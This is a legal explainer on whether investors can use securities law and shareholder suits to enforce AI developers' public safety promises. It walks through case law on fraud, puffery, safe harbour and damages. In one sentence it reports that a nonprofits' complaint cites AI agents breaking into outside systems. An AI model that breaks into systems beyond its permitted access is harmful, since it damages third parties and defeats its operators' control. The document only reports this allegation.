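# Whether investor lawsuits can enforce a company's public AI safety promises

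## What an AI safety promise is and who can sue over it

An AI safety promise is a company's public statement about what it does or will do to keep its AI systems safe. Companies that build the most advanced models describe the tests they run before a release, the safeguards they will add as models become more capable, and sometimes the conditions under which they would hold a model back. Many of these promises appear in a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities, tests and safeguards for its most advanced models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares a dozen of these policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The common elements include a commitment to stop deploying a model if a dangerous capability appears before the protections against it are ready.

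If a developer publicly promises to test a model before release and does not, government agencies can sometimes sue, but members of the public mostly can't. Investors may have an indirect case. The skipped test alone does not give them a claim, so they have to show that the promise misled them when they traded the company's shares, or that the directors ignored the risk the test was meant to catch.

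Real disputes are less clear-cut than that hypothetical. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups feared Google DeepMind's novel way of releasing models was failing its public commitments. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google appears to have relied on an older model's evaluations, and xAI published its framework six months after the deadline. Whether a test of an older model counts as a test of the new one depends on exactly what the company promised, so the analysis has to start with the wording.

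### Four kinds of promise

The easiest promise to hold against a company is a statement of present practice. On its Transparency Hub, a web page last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic writes: "Before releasing new models, we conduct thorough testing to identify potential risks." A plaintiff who obtained the company's internal records could compare them with that statement, though the defence could dispute what counts as "thorough". Other statements on the page differ a lot in how easily an outsider could check them. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, but not whether two-party controls really protect its models.

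A commitment about future conduct is harder to sue over. The Transparency Hub also contains one of these: "When models reach certain capability thresholds, we will implement additional safeguards." Under the White House's earlier *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to limit access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to staff whose jobs require it. Breaking such a commitment does not make it a lie, because fraud depends on what the speaker knew and intended when making the statement. The company may have meant it in 2023 and changed its mind in 2025. Companies also keep the right to revise their commitments. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as designed to evolve, and updated it in February 2026.

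It can be hard to find out whether a company kept a safety promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, and 11 of them scored zero on the promise to secure model weights. A zero means that the company showed the public no evidence of compliance. The company may still have kept the promise, and a would-be plaintiff can't tell from outside.

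Other safety promises are aspirations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, mentions the company's "commitment" to AI "safety and responsibility". It is hard to think of a fact that would prove this false. Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", is another example. Courts use the term "puffery" for statements so vague or promotional that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

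A purpose written into the company's charter has legal force but very little content. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". This commitment has legal effect because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, rightly called this a bigger deal than Google's motto, because directors have no legal duty to follow a motto. But the purpose clause does not mention tests, thresholds or model weights, so a board could skip a particular test and still argue that it had balanced everything it was required to balance.

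Many sentences fit more than one of these categories. "We test our models before release" describes what the company does now, but most readers will also take it as a promise about the next model. If a case depends on such a sentence, the plaintiff will probably call it a statement of fact and the company will call it a plan.

### Why the public can rarely enforce a promise

American courts mostly enforce bargains, rather than promises made for nothing in return. A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is something given in exchange. A company that posts a safety framework on its website neither asks for nor receives anything from readers in exchange, so consideration is missing.

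After the attacks of September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, although the privacy policy on its website suggested that it would not share them in this way. Passengers sued for breach of contract. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004), a federal court in North Dakota dismissed the claim, partly because broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, and partly because the passengers had not alleged that they ever read the policy. These passengers had at least bought tickets, so someone who is not a customer of an AI company would have an even weaker contract claim over its safety promises.

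Even without a bargain, American courts can enforce a promise under the doctrine of promissory estoppel if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. But most members of the public would struggle to name anything they would have done differently if a developer had never promised to test its models. Relying on a policy also does not look very reasonable when its publisher openly reserves the right to rewrite it.

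Some public promises work as contracts. Anthropic's bug bounty programmes, for example, offer to pay outsiders for a specific act, finding vulnerabilities in its systems, and a researcher who does so has a decent claim to the money. Safety frameworks make no such offer. The White House commitments didn't create rights for the government either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the announcement contained no terms on enforcement or compliance.

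Customers are better placed to sue, but only over what they paid for. *Man Claims Anthropic's Upgraded Subscriptions Don't Provide Advertised Access* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a subscriber sued Anthropic in June 2026, alleging that its expensive plans gave much less than the advertised "20 times" the use of cheaper ones. Anthropic has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its terms would not have misled a reasonable consumer. That dispute is about how much use a plan includes. A customer who sued over skipped safety tests would have to show that the testing promise affected the purchase and that the customer lost money because the promise was broken.

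Public authorities have more freedom to act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without showing a contract, as lawyers at two firms pointed out about the White House commitments. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* explains that the agency looks at the net impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer, so careful drafting may not protect a company whose overall message was misleading. According to Model Republic, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. This turns part of what used to be voluntary into law, but under SB 53 the state attorney general, not private citizens, can seek penalties. Anthropic now keeps a compliance framework for SB 53 and similar rules separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which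 it still calls voluntary and which can go beyond what regulation requires. SB 53 gives nobody a way to enforce any commitments that do go beyond those requirements.

Private groups without shares can try other laws. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems, and want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. A private plaintiff can use this law only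 after losing money or property, so the nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work. In a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that such a diversion can count as a loss of money or property.

The nonprofits' theory in this case would work just as well against a developer that had never promised anything. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. It then quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's acknowledgement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In early December 2026 the suit was three weeks old, too recent to show whether a court would accept the theory.

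### What an investor has that a bystander lacks

An investor has two legal relationships that a bystander does not. The first comes from trading. The price an investor pays for a share reflects what the company has told the market. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against misleading statements and fraud in connection with buying or selling securities, protects that transaction even if the investor has no contract with the company about safety. The second relationship comes from ownership. Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a shareholder can ask a court to enforce those duties.

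Shareholders can bring two kinds of lawsuit. In a direct suit, they sue over their own loss and keep what they recover. When thousands of people traded on the same statement, the suit is usually a securities class action, in which one investor represents them all. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers, and any recovery goes to the company. Derivative suits exist because the board normally decides whom the company sues, and boards seldom sue their own members. Delaware courts distinguish the two kinds by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery, a test the state's supreme court set out in *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004).

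One episode can produce both direct and derivative claims. Suppose a listed developer states on its website that it tests every model, but it skipped the tests on its newest one. An investor buys 100 shares at $95. The model then does serious damage, the truth about the tests comes out, and the shares fall to $80. If the revelation caused the whole fall, the investor lost $1,500 because of a misleading statement and has a direct claim. The company also pays $2 billion to the people its model harmed. Because that loss is the company's, a shareholder who can show that the directors are to blame for it has a derivative claim. If the directors or their insurers pay $200 million, the money goes to the company, and the investor benefits only slightly, through the shares they own.

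A judge is unlikely to order the company to run the test in either suit. Securities law forbids misleading investors but doesn't forbid releasing untested models, so a developer is no longer misleading anyone once it deletes the sentence from its website and tells the market. Courts also generally keep injunctions for harm that money can't repair, and money can repair a loss on shares. In derivative suits, judges are wary of running companies, so a judgment normally makes directors pay for past failures and leaves the next decision about testing to the board. The nonprofits in San Francisco are asking for the sort of order that investors rarely obtain.

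### Which developers have shareholders who can sue

Investors' ability to sue depends heavily on whether a developer's shares trade publicly, because a market price makes their losses visible and public trading spreads those losses over enough people to pay for a class action. The state of incorporation also matters because its law governs the directors' duties. The table shows the position of the main US developers in December 2026, except that the states of incorporation for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are as of 2025.

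| Developer | Listed or private | State of incorporation | Public benefit corporation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google) | Listed | Delaware | No |
| Meta | Listed | Delaware | No |
| Microsoft | Listed | Washington | No |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Texas | No |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Delaware | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private | Delaware | Yes |

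Two of the six went public in the past six months. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, though its bylaws narrow its shareholders' access to court. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. Its new shareholders have little say through voting, so those who are unhappy can sell or sue. Under the structure described in the Anthropic filing, a trust elects most of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Delaware generally lets shareholders bring derivative suits only over wrongs that happened while they owned shares, so someone who bought on the first day of trading can't bring one over a test that Anthropic skipped in 2025.

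OpenAI has not yet gone public. It submitted a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026 but did not settle on a date for listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner. Most recently, on 4 November, its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until it lists, its investors are mostly large funds and business partners. Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, so a fund that OpenAI misled could sue. A fund of that size can also negotiate for a safety promise in its investment contract, which the public can't do.

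## What investors must prove to show securities fraud

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer skips a test for biological-weapons capabilities on a new model, and a newspaper later finds out. Whether investors have a fraud claim depends heavily on whether the company had written "safety is our priority", "we will test every model before release" or "we have tested every model before release". The law treats these statements very differently, even though most readers would find them about equally reassuring.

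Timing also matters. In this example, the developer puts the sentence on its website in January, releases the untested model in May, and repeats the sentence in a quarterly report to the SEC in August. The newspaper story comes out in October, and the shares fall from $100 to $88.

The investors would probably sue under Rule 10b-5, which forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California, lists six things that investors must prove:

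- a material misrepresentation or omission
- scienter, meaning intent to deceive or severe recklessness
- a connection between the statement and the purchase or sale of a security
- reliance on the statement
- a financial loss
- loss causation, the link between the misleading statement and that loss

Investors have to make much of this case before they see the company's internal documents. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires them to identify each misleading statement, explain why it misled, and set out facts that strongly suggest scienter. It also generally stops them from demanding internal records until the judge has ruled on the defendant's motion to dismiss the case. The company holds the records of its safety tests, so investors usually need a leak, a former employee or a regulator's findings to get started.

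Investors can usually show the required connection between a company's statement and securities trading, even if the company wrote the statement for a technical audience. In *In re Carter-Wallace, Inc. Securities Litigation* (1998), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that drug advertisements in medical journals could meet this requirement, because market analysts might use them to judge the company's prospects. A developer's published safety report could qualify for the same reason.

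### False when made

A statement has to be false or misleading when the company makes it. If a developer says in January that it "will test every model before release" and then skips the tests in May, that does not by itself make the January statement fraudulent. Investors would need evidence that in January nobody intended to run the tests, or that the managers already knew they couldn't. The US Supreme Court accepted a claim of this kind in *Wharf (Holdings) v. United International Holdings* (2001), where a company sold an option to buy shares while secretly intending never to honour it. Proof of a secret intention is rare, though, and a developer that decided only in May to skip the tests to meet a launch deadline had no such intention in January.

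The August report is more useful to the investors. By then the company had broken its promise, and a reader would take "we will test every model before release" to describe a policy the company was following. The investors could argue that repeating the sentence without mentioning the exception misled the market. The company would answer that it was talking about future models.

The statement "We have tested every model before release" was true in January but false in August. If the company had never repeated it, the investors would have to argue that leaving it on the website after May was itself misleading. Courts recognise a duty to update old statements only narrowly, if at all. A "last updated" date, like the one on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, helps the company by showing readers how old the statement is.

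### Puffery and context

"Safety is our priority" is probably puffery, even if the executives knew of a serious problem when they said it. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for three years. Executives allegedly read an internal memo about the bug and decided to keep it quiet, and the public learned of it only when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it about six months later. Rhode Island, suing for its state pension fund, challenged a dozen statements by Google and its parent, Alphabet. The Ninth Circuit rejected the challenges to ten of them, including Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's claim that the company had a "very robust and strong privacy program". The court required a concrete description of the past or present that differed from the facts.

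Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a suit against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. A federal court in Ohio rejected the claim over Upstart calling its model a "fairly magical thing", but not the one over its stated "significant advantage" over models that use traditional FICO credit scores. The statement about an advantage could be checked, as could a developer's statement that it had tested every model.

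Even a specific statement may not support a fraud claim once a court reads it alongside the company's other publications. The drug company Talphera sold an opioid tablet that goes under the tongue and promoted it with the slogan "Tongue and Done". Investors sued, arguing that giving the drug was more complicated than the slogan suggested. According to Cooley, the law firm that defended Talphera, the Ninth Circuit rejected the suit in August 2025 because a reasonable investor would have considered the surrounding warnings and the company's SEC filings as well as the slogan. An AI developer could make the same argument about the statement "we have tested every model before release" if its safety framework exempts updated versions of tested models from new tests.

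The Talphera investors also had a warning letter in which the Food and Drug Administration called the promotion false or misleading under drug law. The court held that the letter did not settle whether the promotion was misleading under securities law, where the test is how a reasonable investor would read the statement. A state attorney general's finding that a developer had broken its safety framework might carry similarly little weight in proving falsity, although it could give investors facts they would otherwise struggle to get.

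### Opinions

Developers often put "we believe" in front of a safety claim. The leading case on such wording is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares argued that the statement was therefore untrue. The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

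An opinion can mislead investors in three ways. The speaker may not hold it. The speaker may support it with a false fact, for example by saying "we believe the model is safe because it passed our biological-weapons test" when it did not. Or the speaker may leave out facts about how they formed the opinion. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have made some legal inquiry, so the statement could mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer. Similarly, "we believe this model is safe to release" could mislead if nobody had tested the model.

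A company can state an opinion without disclosing every doubt about it. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a junior lawyer who questions a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. Leaving out the junior lawyer's view would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer proved right. A safety researcher who objected to a release and lost the argument would often be in the same position. The result would be different if most of the safety team had objected, or if the company had stated its opinion in such detail that readers would assume it had investigated thoroughly.

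*Omnicare* arose under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements that companies file before selling shares to the public. The Ninth Circuit extended *Omnicare*'s approach to Rule 10b-5 in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017).

### Silence and half-truths

If the developer had never mentioned testing, its investors would have no Rule 10b-5 claim over the missing test. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a company that stored heavy fuel oil had not told investors about an international rule that would cut demand for the fuel. Its shares fell 41% when it announced that customers were using less storage, partly because the market for the fuel had declined. The investors argued that SEC regulations required the company to disclose such trends. The Court held unanimously that leaving out information,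 even information the SEC requires, supports a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths, which are accurate statements that omit something critical. Suppose a developer reports that its model passed four safety tests without mentioning a fifth that it failed. Most readers would assume that the four results were a fair account of the testing. "Safety is our priority" is too vague to create such an expectation about any particular test, so a developer that said only this and didn't disclose the failed test would be staying silent rather than telling a half-truth.

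### Promises about the future

The 1995 Act also contains a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which protects certain predictions and plans from private lawsuits. A company can qualify by labelling the statement as forward-looking and attaching meaningful warnings about what might prevent it from coming true. It can also qualify if the investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

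*Wochos v. Tesla* shows how far the safe harbour extends. In 2017 Tesla told investors that it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but it fell far short. A federal judge in California dismissed the investors' suit in 2018 but allowed them to amend it. A&O Shearman's *Northern District of California Dismisses Securities Class* quotes the judge's statement that the securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets". In 2021 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the amended complaint. The investors had argued that "on track" described the present state of the factory. The court replied that announcing any goal implies that it is achievable, so treating "on track" as a separate statement of present fact would leave little of the safe harbour. Tesla later raised the same defence against investors who sued over its self-driving claims.

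"We will test every model before release" is a plan about future operations, so it fits the safe harbour well. The developer could warn that competition or staff shortages might lead it to release a model before testing is complete. In the Ninth Circuit, the safe harbour protects a plan with adequate warnings even if the speaker privately doubted it. This rule is generous to companies that make safety promises, because their warnings can describe exactly how they expect to break them.

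The warnings must not mislead investors about the present. By August the developer knew it had already released an untested model, and a warning that testing "could" slip would conceal this. The statement "We have tested every model before release" gets no protection, even in the same paragraph as a plan, because it describes the past.

### Risks that have already happened

Investors in the Google+ case won on the company's risk warnings, though they lost on its general assurances. In its annual report for 2017, Alphabet warned that concerns about its privacy practices could damage its reputation and results. In its quarterly reports of April and July 2018, after Google had discovered the bug, Alphabet reported no material changes to its risk factors. The Ninth Circuit held that a warning about what "could" happen can mislead investors if the company knows that it has already happened.

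Alphabet replied that Google had fixed the bug before filing the reports. The court rejected this argument because fixing the software did not undo the consequences of exposing the data for three years, and the memo had described other weaknesses too. It also thought a security failure was especially likely to matter to investors when the business depended on users' trust. A developer that quietly ran the missing test in June might therefore still have something to disclose in August, particularly if it sells to cautious customers such as banks and hospitals. If the test found no problems, the omission would look less important.

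The Ninth Circuit went a little further in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (amended December 2023). Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to user data could harm its business, but the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained such data. The majority held that the warning could be misleading because the improper access had already occurred, even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. A dissenting judge objected that the investors had not shown that Facebook knew, when it filed the report, that its business or reputation had already suffered.

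This line of cases could help investors even if the company's only safety promise was "safety is our priority". Listed companies have to describe their main risks. If the developer's August report warned that inadequate testing could damage its reputation, and its managers knew about the skipped test, the investors could base their claim on that warning rather than the slogan.

However, the warning must relate to the event that occurred. Facebook had also warned about security breaches and about losing public trust in its products. The court found neither warning misleading because neither related to Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data. A company can also protect itself by admitting that similar problems have occurred. In *Wochos*, Tesla had acknowledged in its warning about production challenges that it was already experiencing some.

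Other courts may not follow the Ninth Circuit. In an unpublished 2015 decision, *Bondali v. Yum! Brands*, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, held that a warning about future harm generally gives investors no information about the present. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it on 22 November 2024 without ruling on the merits, according to the Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Facebook, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Amalgamated Bank, et al*. Several leading AI developers are based in California, so the Ninth Circuit's approach will govern many investor suits against them.

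### What the executives knew

A false statement is not fraud if the people responsible for it believed it. In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that the inference of scienter (intent to deceive or, in lower courts, recklessness) must be "cogent" and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation for the company's conduct. In the Ninth Circuit, recklessness counts only if it is extreme, meaning the speaker knew of the danger of misleading investors or it was too obvious to miss.

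To decide what a company knew, courts generally look at what its senior officers knew. Suppose an engineer skipped the biological-weapons test to meet a deadline and told nobody. The chief executive then signed the August report, which stated that the company had tested every model. The statement was false, but the obvious explanation is that the chief executive didn't know about the skipped test, so a Rule 10b-5 claim would probably fail.

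A written record that reached senior executives would change the result. In the Google+ case, the investors alleged that the internal memo had gone to Pichai and other senior executives. They did not allege that Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, had read it, but Pichai reported to Page, and the two had approved a plan to shut Google+ down because of the problems in the memo. The Ninth Circuit found it implausible that Pichai had hidden the reason from Page. It did not require the investors to show that executives had sold shares before the news came out, a common way to suggest a motive for fraud. A safety framework that requires a senior executive to approve each release would help investors in the same way, because the executive would probably have to see which tests were missing.

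The investors who sued Facebook had no such record. A spokesperson had told journalists that the company's investigation into Cambridge Analytica had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. According to the Ninth Circuit, the investors had shown at most that the spokesperson should have known better, and carelessness, even a "head-scratching mistake", is not fraud.

Disagreements about what counts as testing are even harder for investors. "Tested" could mean two months of work by outside specialists or an afternoon of automated questions. If the developer had run a short test instead of skipping it, its executives could say they honestly thought it counted. Former employees might testify that the test was worthless, but the Talphera investors also relied on former employees, and the court attributed some of their complaints to a good-faith difference of opinion. As Cooley notes, the court added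 that "flimsy" evidence of falsity necessarily weakens the case for scienter. Vague wording therefore makes a statement harder to prove false and the people who made it easier to believe.

### Reliance and generic statements

Very few shareholders read safety frameworks. If each investor had to prove they had read the developer's promise and bought shares because of it, a class action would be almost impossible. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed investors to rely on the market price instead. In an efficient market, a share's price reflects important public information, including false information. Courts therefore presume that anyone who bought at that price relied on the company's public statements. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

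The investors can argue that the statement kept the price from falling, even if it didn't push the price up. The market may have already assumed that the developer tested its models, in which case "we have tested every model before release" would not have raised the price in August. The investors would then argue that the price would have fallen if the company had told the truth.

An effect on the share price is hardest to prove when the company's statement was generic. Goldman Sachs had told investors that its clients' interests always came first and that it had extensive procedures for dealing with conflicts of interest. Its shares fell after the SEC accused it of concealing a conflict from clients, and shareholders sued. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that judges should consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether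 it affected the price. If the statement is general and the later revelation is specific, the revelation may not have corrected anything the statement led investors to believe. In 2023 the federal appeals court in New York ordered the lower court to decertify the class, which meant the shareholders could no longer sue as a group.

Even if a claim based on "safety is our priority" survived the motion to dismiss, it would probably fail here, because the statement conveys so little about the missing biological-weapons test. The October story directly contradicts "we have tested every model before release". It contradicts "we will test every model before release" almost as directly, but investors suing over that statement would still have to overcome the safe harbour.

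### Loss causation

The investors must then connect their loss to the falsehood. Usually they show that the truth came out and the share price fell in response. Facebook's shares fell almost 7% on the first trading day after the main Cambridge Analytica stories in March 2018, and nearly 18% within a week, losing more than $100 billion in market value. Facebook pointed out that newspapers had written about Cambridge Analytica earlier. The Ninth Circuit held that those articles had only raised the possibility of misconduct, so investors could plausibly claim that they learned the truth in March.

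A disclosure doesn't count if it repeats what the market already knew. This is a difficulty in AI safety cases because outsiders sometimes discover a missing test by reading the developer's own report on a model. If the October story were based entirely on a report published in May, the company could argue that its share price had reflected the missing test for months.

The share price may also not fall when the truth comes out, because many investors would be pleased that the model was released early. Without a fall, they have no loss to recover. A large fall is more likely if the model causes serious harm, but the company can then argue that the harm caused the fall, not its statements about testing. The investors would have to show that the test would probably have revealed the danger. The Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Mineworkers' Pension Scheme v. First Solar* (2018) that a loss can count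 even if the fraud is never revealed to the market, provided that the facts the company concealed caused the loss.

### Section 11 and the registration statement

Investors have less to prove if the false statement appears in a registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contained an untrue statement of material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact that was required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove scienter and normally don't have to prove reliance. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

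If the developer had said "we have tested every model before release" in the registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO) in August, it would be liable even if the engineer had told nobody about the skipped test. Loss causation would also be easier for investors, because the company would have to prove that something else caused the fall in price.

Investors have a stronger claim over "We will test every model before release" under Section 11 than they had in January under Rule 10b-5, because the safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not cover statements made in connection with an IPO. They still have to show that the sentence was untrue or misleading when the registration statement took effect. A sincere intention to test future models would be a good defence, unless the company had left out facts that made the promise unrealistic, such as having no staff able to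 run the tests. Specific warnings can also keep a prediction from being misleading under an older court doctrine called "bespeaks caution", which applies to IPOs too. Investors would have no better claim over "Safety is our priority", because Section 11 also requires a material statement.

Section 11 covers only the registration statement, so investors could not use it to sue over a false sentence on the developer's website. They must also sue within one year of when they discovered the falsehood or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering, compared with two and five years under Rule 10b-5. If a skipped test came to light four years after the IPO, investors could no longer sue under Section 11 but could still use Rule 10b-5.

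Investors must also trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. Slack, a workplace messaging company, joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2019 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell directly to the public. The public could buy 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones from the start, and one buyer, Fiyyaz Pirani, could not tell which kind he had bought. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 11 protects only buyers of registered shares. Lower courts had required tracing since the 1960s, according to Gibson Dunn.

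According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Who May Sue Under Section 11*, the Court left the Ninth Circuit to decide whether Pirani could use Section 12(a)(2), a related provision on misleading prospectuses. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that this provision also requires tracing. Jones Day's *Supreme Court* (2023) notes that buyers who can't trace their shares must rely on claims under the Securities Exchange Act, including Rule 10b-5 claims, and meet its stricter pleading requirements.

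Tracing shares to the offering is easier after a conventional IPO. Existing shareholders, such as early investors and employees, usually agree not to sell for several months, so during that time every share on the market comes from the offering. Once they start selling, registered and unregistered shares mix in the pooled accounts through which brokers hold stock, and later buyers can rarely tell which kind they bought. People who buy directly in an IPO are therefore much better placed to sue under Section 11 than those who buy after these sales begin.

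### Investors who bought before a listing

Someone who bought shares privately before an IPO can't sue under Section 11 over those shares, because they did not come from the registered offering. Rule 10b-5 still applies, but without an efficient market, investors can't use the market price to establish reliance. Each investor has to show that they personally relied on the promise. This might be easier for a large fund than for an ordinary shareholder. If the fund asked the developer in writing whether it had tested every model, and the developer said yes, that answer would be better evidence than a statement on the developer's website.

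The statutory safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. A private developer therefore can't use it to protect a promise such as "we will test every model before release", although courts may still consider the developer's warnings.

The investor must also have bought or sold shares because of the false statement. The US Supreme Court held in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) that people who chose not to trade cannot sue under Rule 10b-5. So a fund that invested in OpenAI in 2024 could not sue under the rule over a false safety statement in 2026 that persuaded it to keep its shares.

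Contract and state law can fill some of these gaps. An investment agreement may contain warranties, which are statements the company guarantees are true and which an investor can enforce without proving scienter. The agreement may also state that the investor relied on nothing outside it, or require disputes to go to arbitration. California's securities law lets a buyer sue the seller over a materially misleading statement without proving reliance, but the seller is not liable if it shows that it took reasonable care and did not know the statement was misleading.

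### How much investors can recover

Damages under Rule 10b-5 generally reflect how much the falsehood inflated the price investors paid. In the example, the shares fell $12 in October, from $100 to $88. An economist compares this fall with how the wider market and similar companies moved on the same day, and concludes that $4 of it had nothing to do with the developer. That leaves $8 a share, so if 50 million shares were affected, damages would be at most $400 million.

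An affected share is one that an investor bought after the false statement and still held when the truth came out. Someone who bought in August and sold in September did both at inflated prices, so they generally have no claim. The wording of the promise also affects how many shares count. If only the August statement was false, shares bought between January and August would not count. If those made up 20 million of the 50 million shares, the ceiling would fall to $240 million.

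To reduce the figure further, the company might argue that part of the remaining $8 reflects fear of new regulation or a rival's product launch that morning. The 1995 Act also limits damages if the price rebounds, by capping them at the difference between the price an investor paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth emerged. If the shares averaged $95 over that period, an investor who had paid $100 could recover at most $5 a share, and the cap for all 50 million shares would be $250 million.

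Section 11 has its own damages formula, which starts from the price the investor paid, capped at the offering price. An investor who paid $100 on the market for a share offered at $90 could claim only $2 if the share was worth $88 when they sued.

Most cases that survive a motion to dismiss end in settlement. Alphabet settled with investors over the Google+ bug for $350 million. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet $350 Million Investor Accord, Legal Fees Approved* (2024) reports that the investors' lawyers received 19% of that, or nearly $67 million.

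## How courts have treated safety statements by oil, mining, aircraft, rail and software companies

Courts have far more experience with safety claims about mines, oil rigs and trains than with frontier safety frameworks. The lawsuits typically follow an accident, such as an explosion or derailment, that causes the share price to fall. Lawyers then search years of annual reports for statements about safety, and a judge decides which statements could support a fraud claim.

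Most of the important rulings were on motions to dismiss, when the judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true. When investors win at that stage, the court has decided only that their allegations would amount to fraud if proved.

### Massey's injury rate and Vale's dams

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had made a safety claim to investors that was unusually easy to check. It reported how often injuries kept its miners off work and said this rate was falling every year. According to Robbins Geller, a law firm on the investors' side, chief executive Don Blankenship also claimed "a better safety performance than the industry" and safety programmes that "far exceed the law".

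Federal mine inspectors later found that managers had kept two sets of inspection books, an accurate one for the company and a sanitised one for the inspectors. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that one miner told investigators Massey would pay injured workers to "sit in the bathhouse" so it didn't have to record their injuries. If that was true, the injury rate was wrong. In March 2012 Judge Irene Berger refused to dismiss the suit, *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*. She accepted that the explosion could itself be the risk hidden by Massey's statements coming true, which helped the investors show loss causation. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, settled for $265 million.

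Criminal prosecutors had less success with a vaguer statement, Massey's assurance to shareholders after the explosion that it did not condone violations of mine safety rules. In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate those rules but acquitted him of misleading investors and the SEC. Prosecutors have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, so the acquittal doesn't show that the investors' civil claims were weak.

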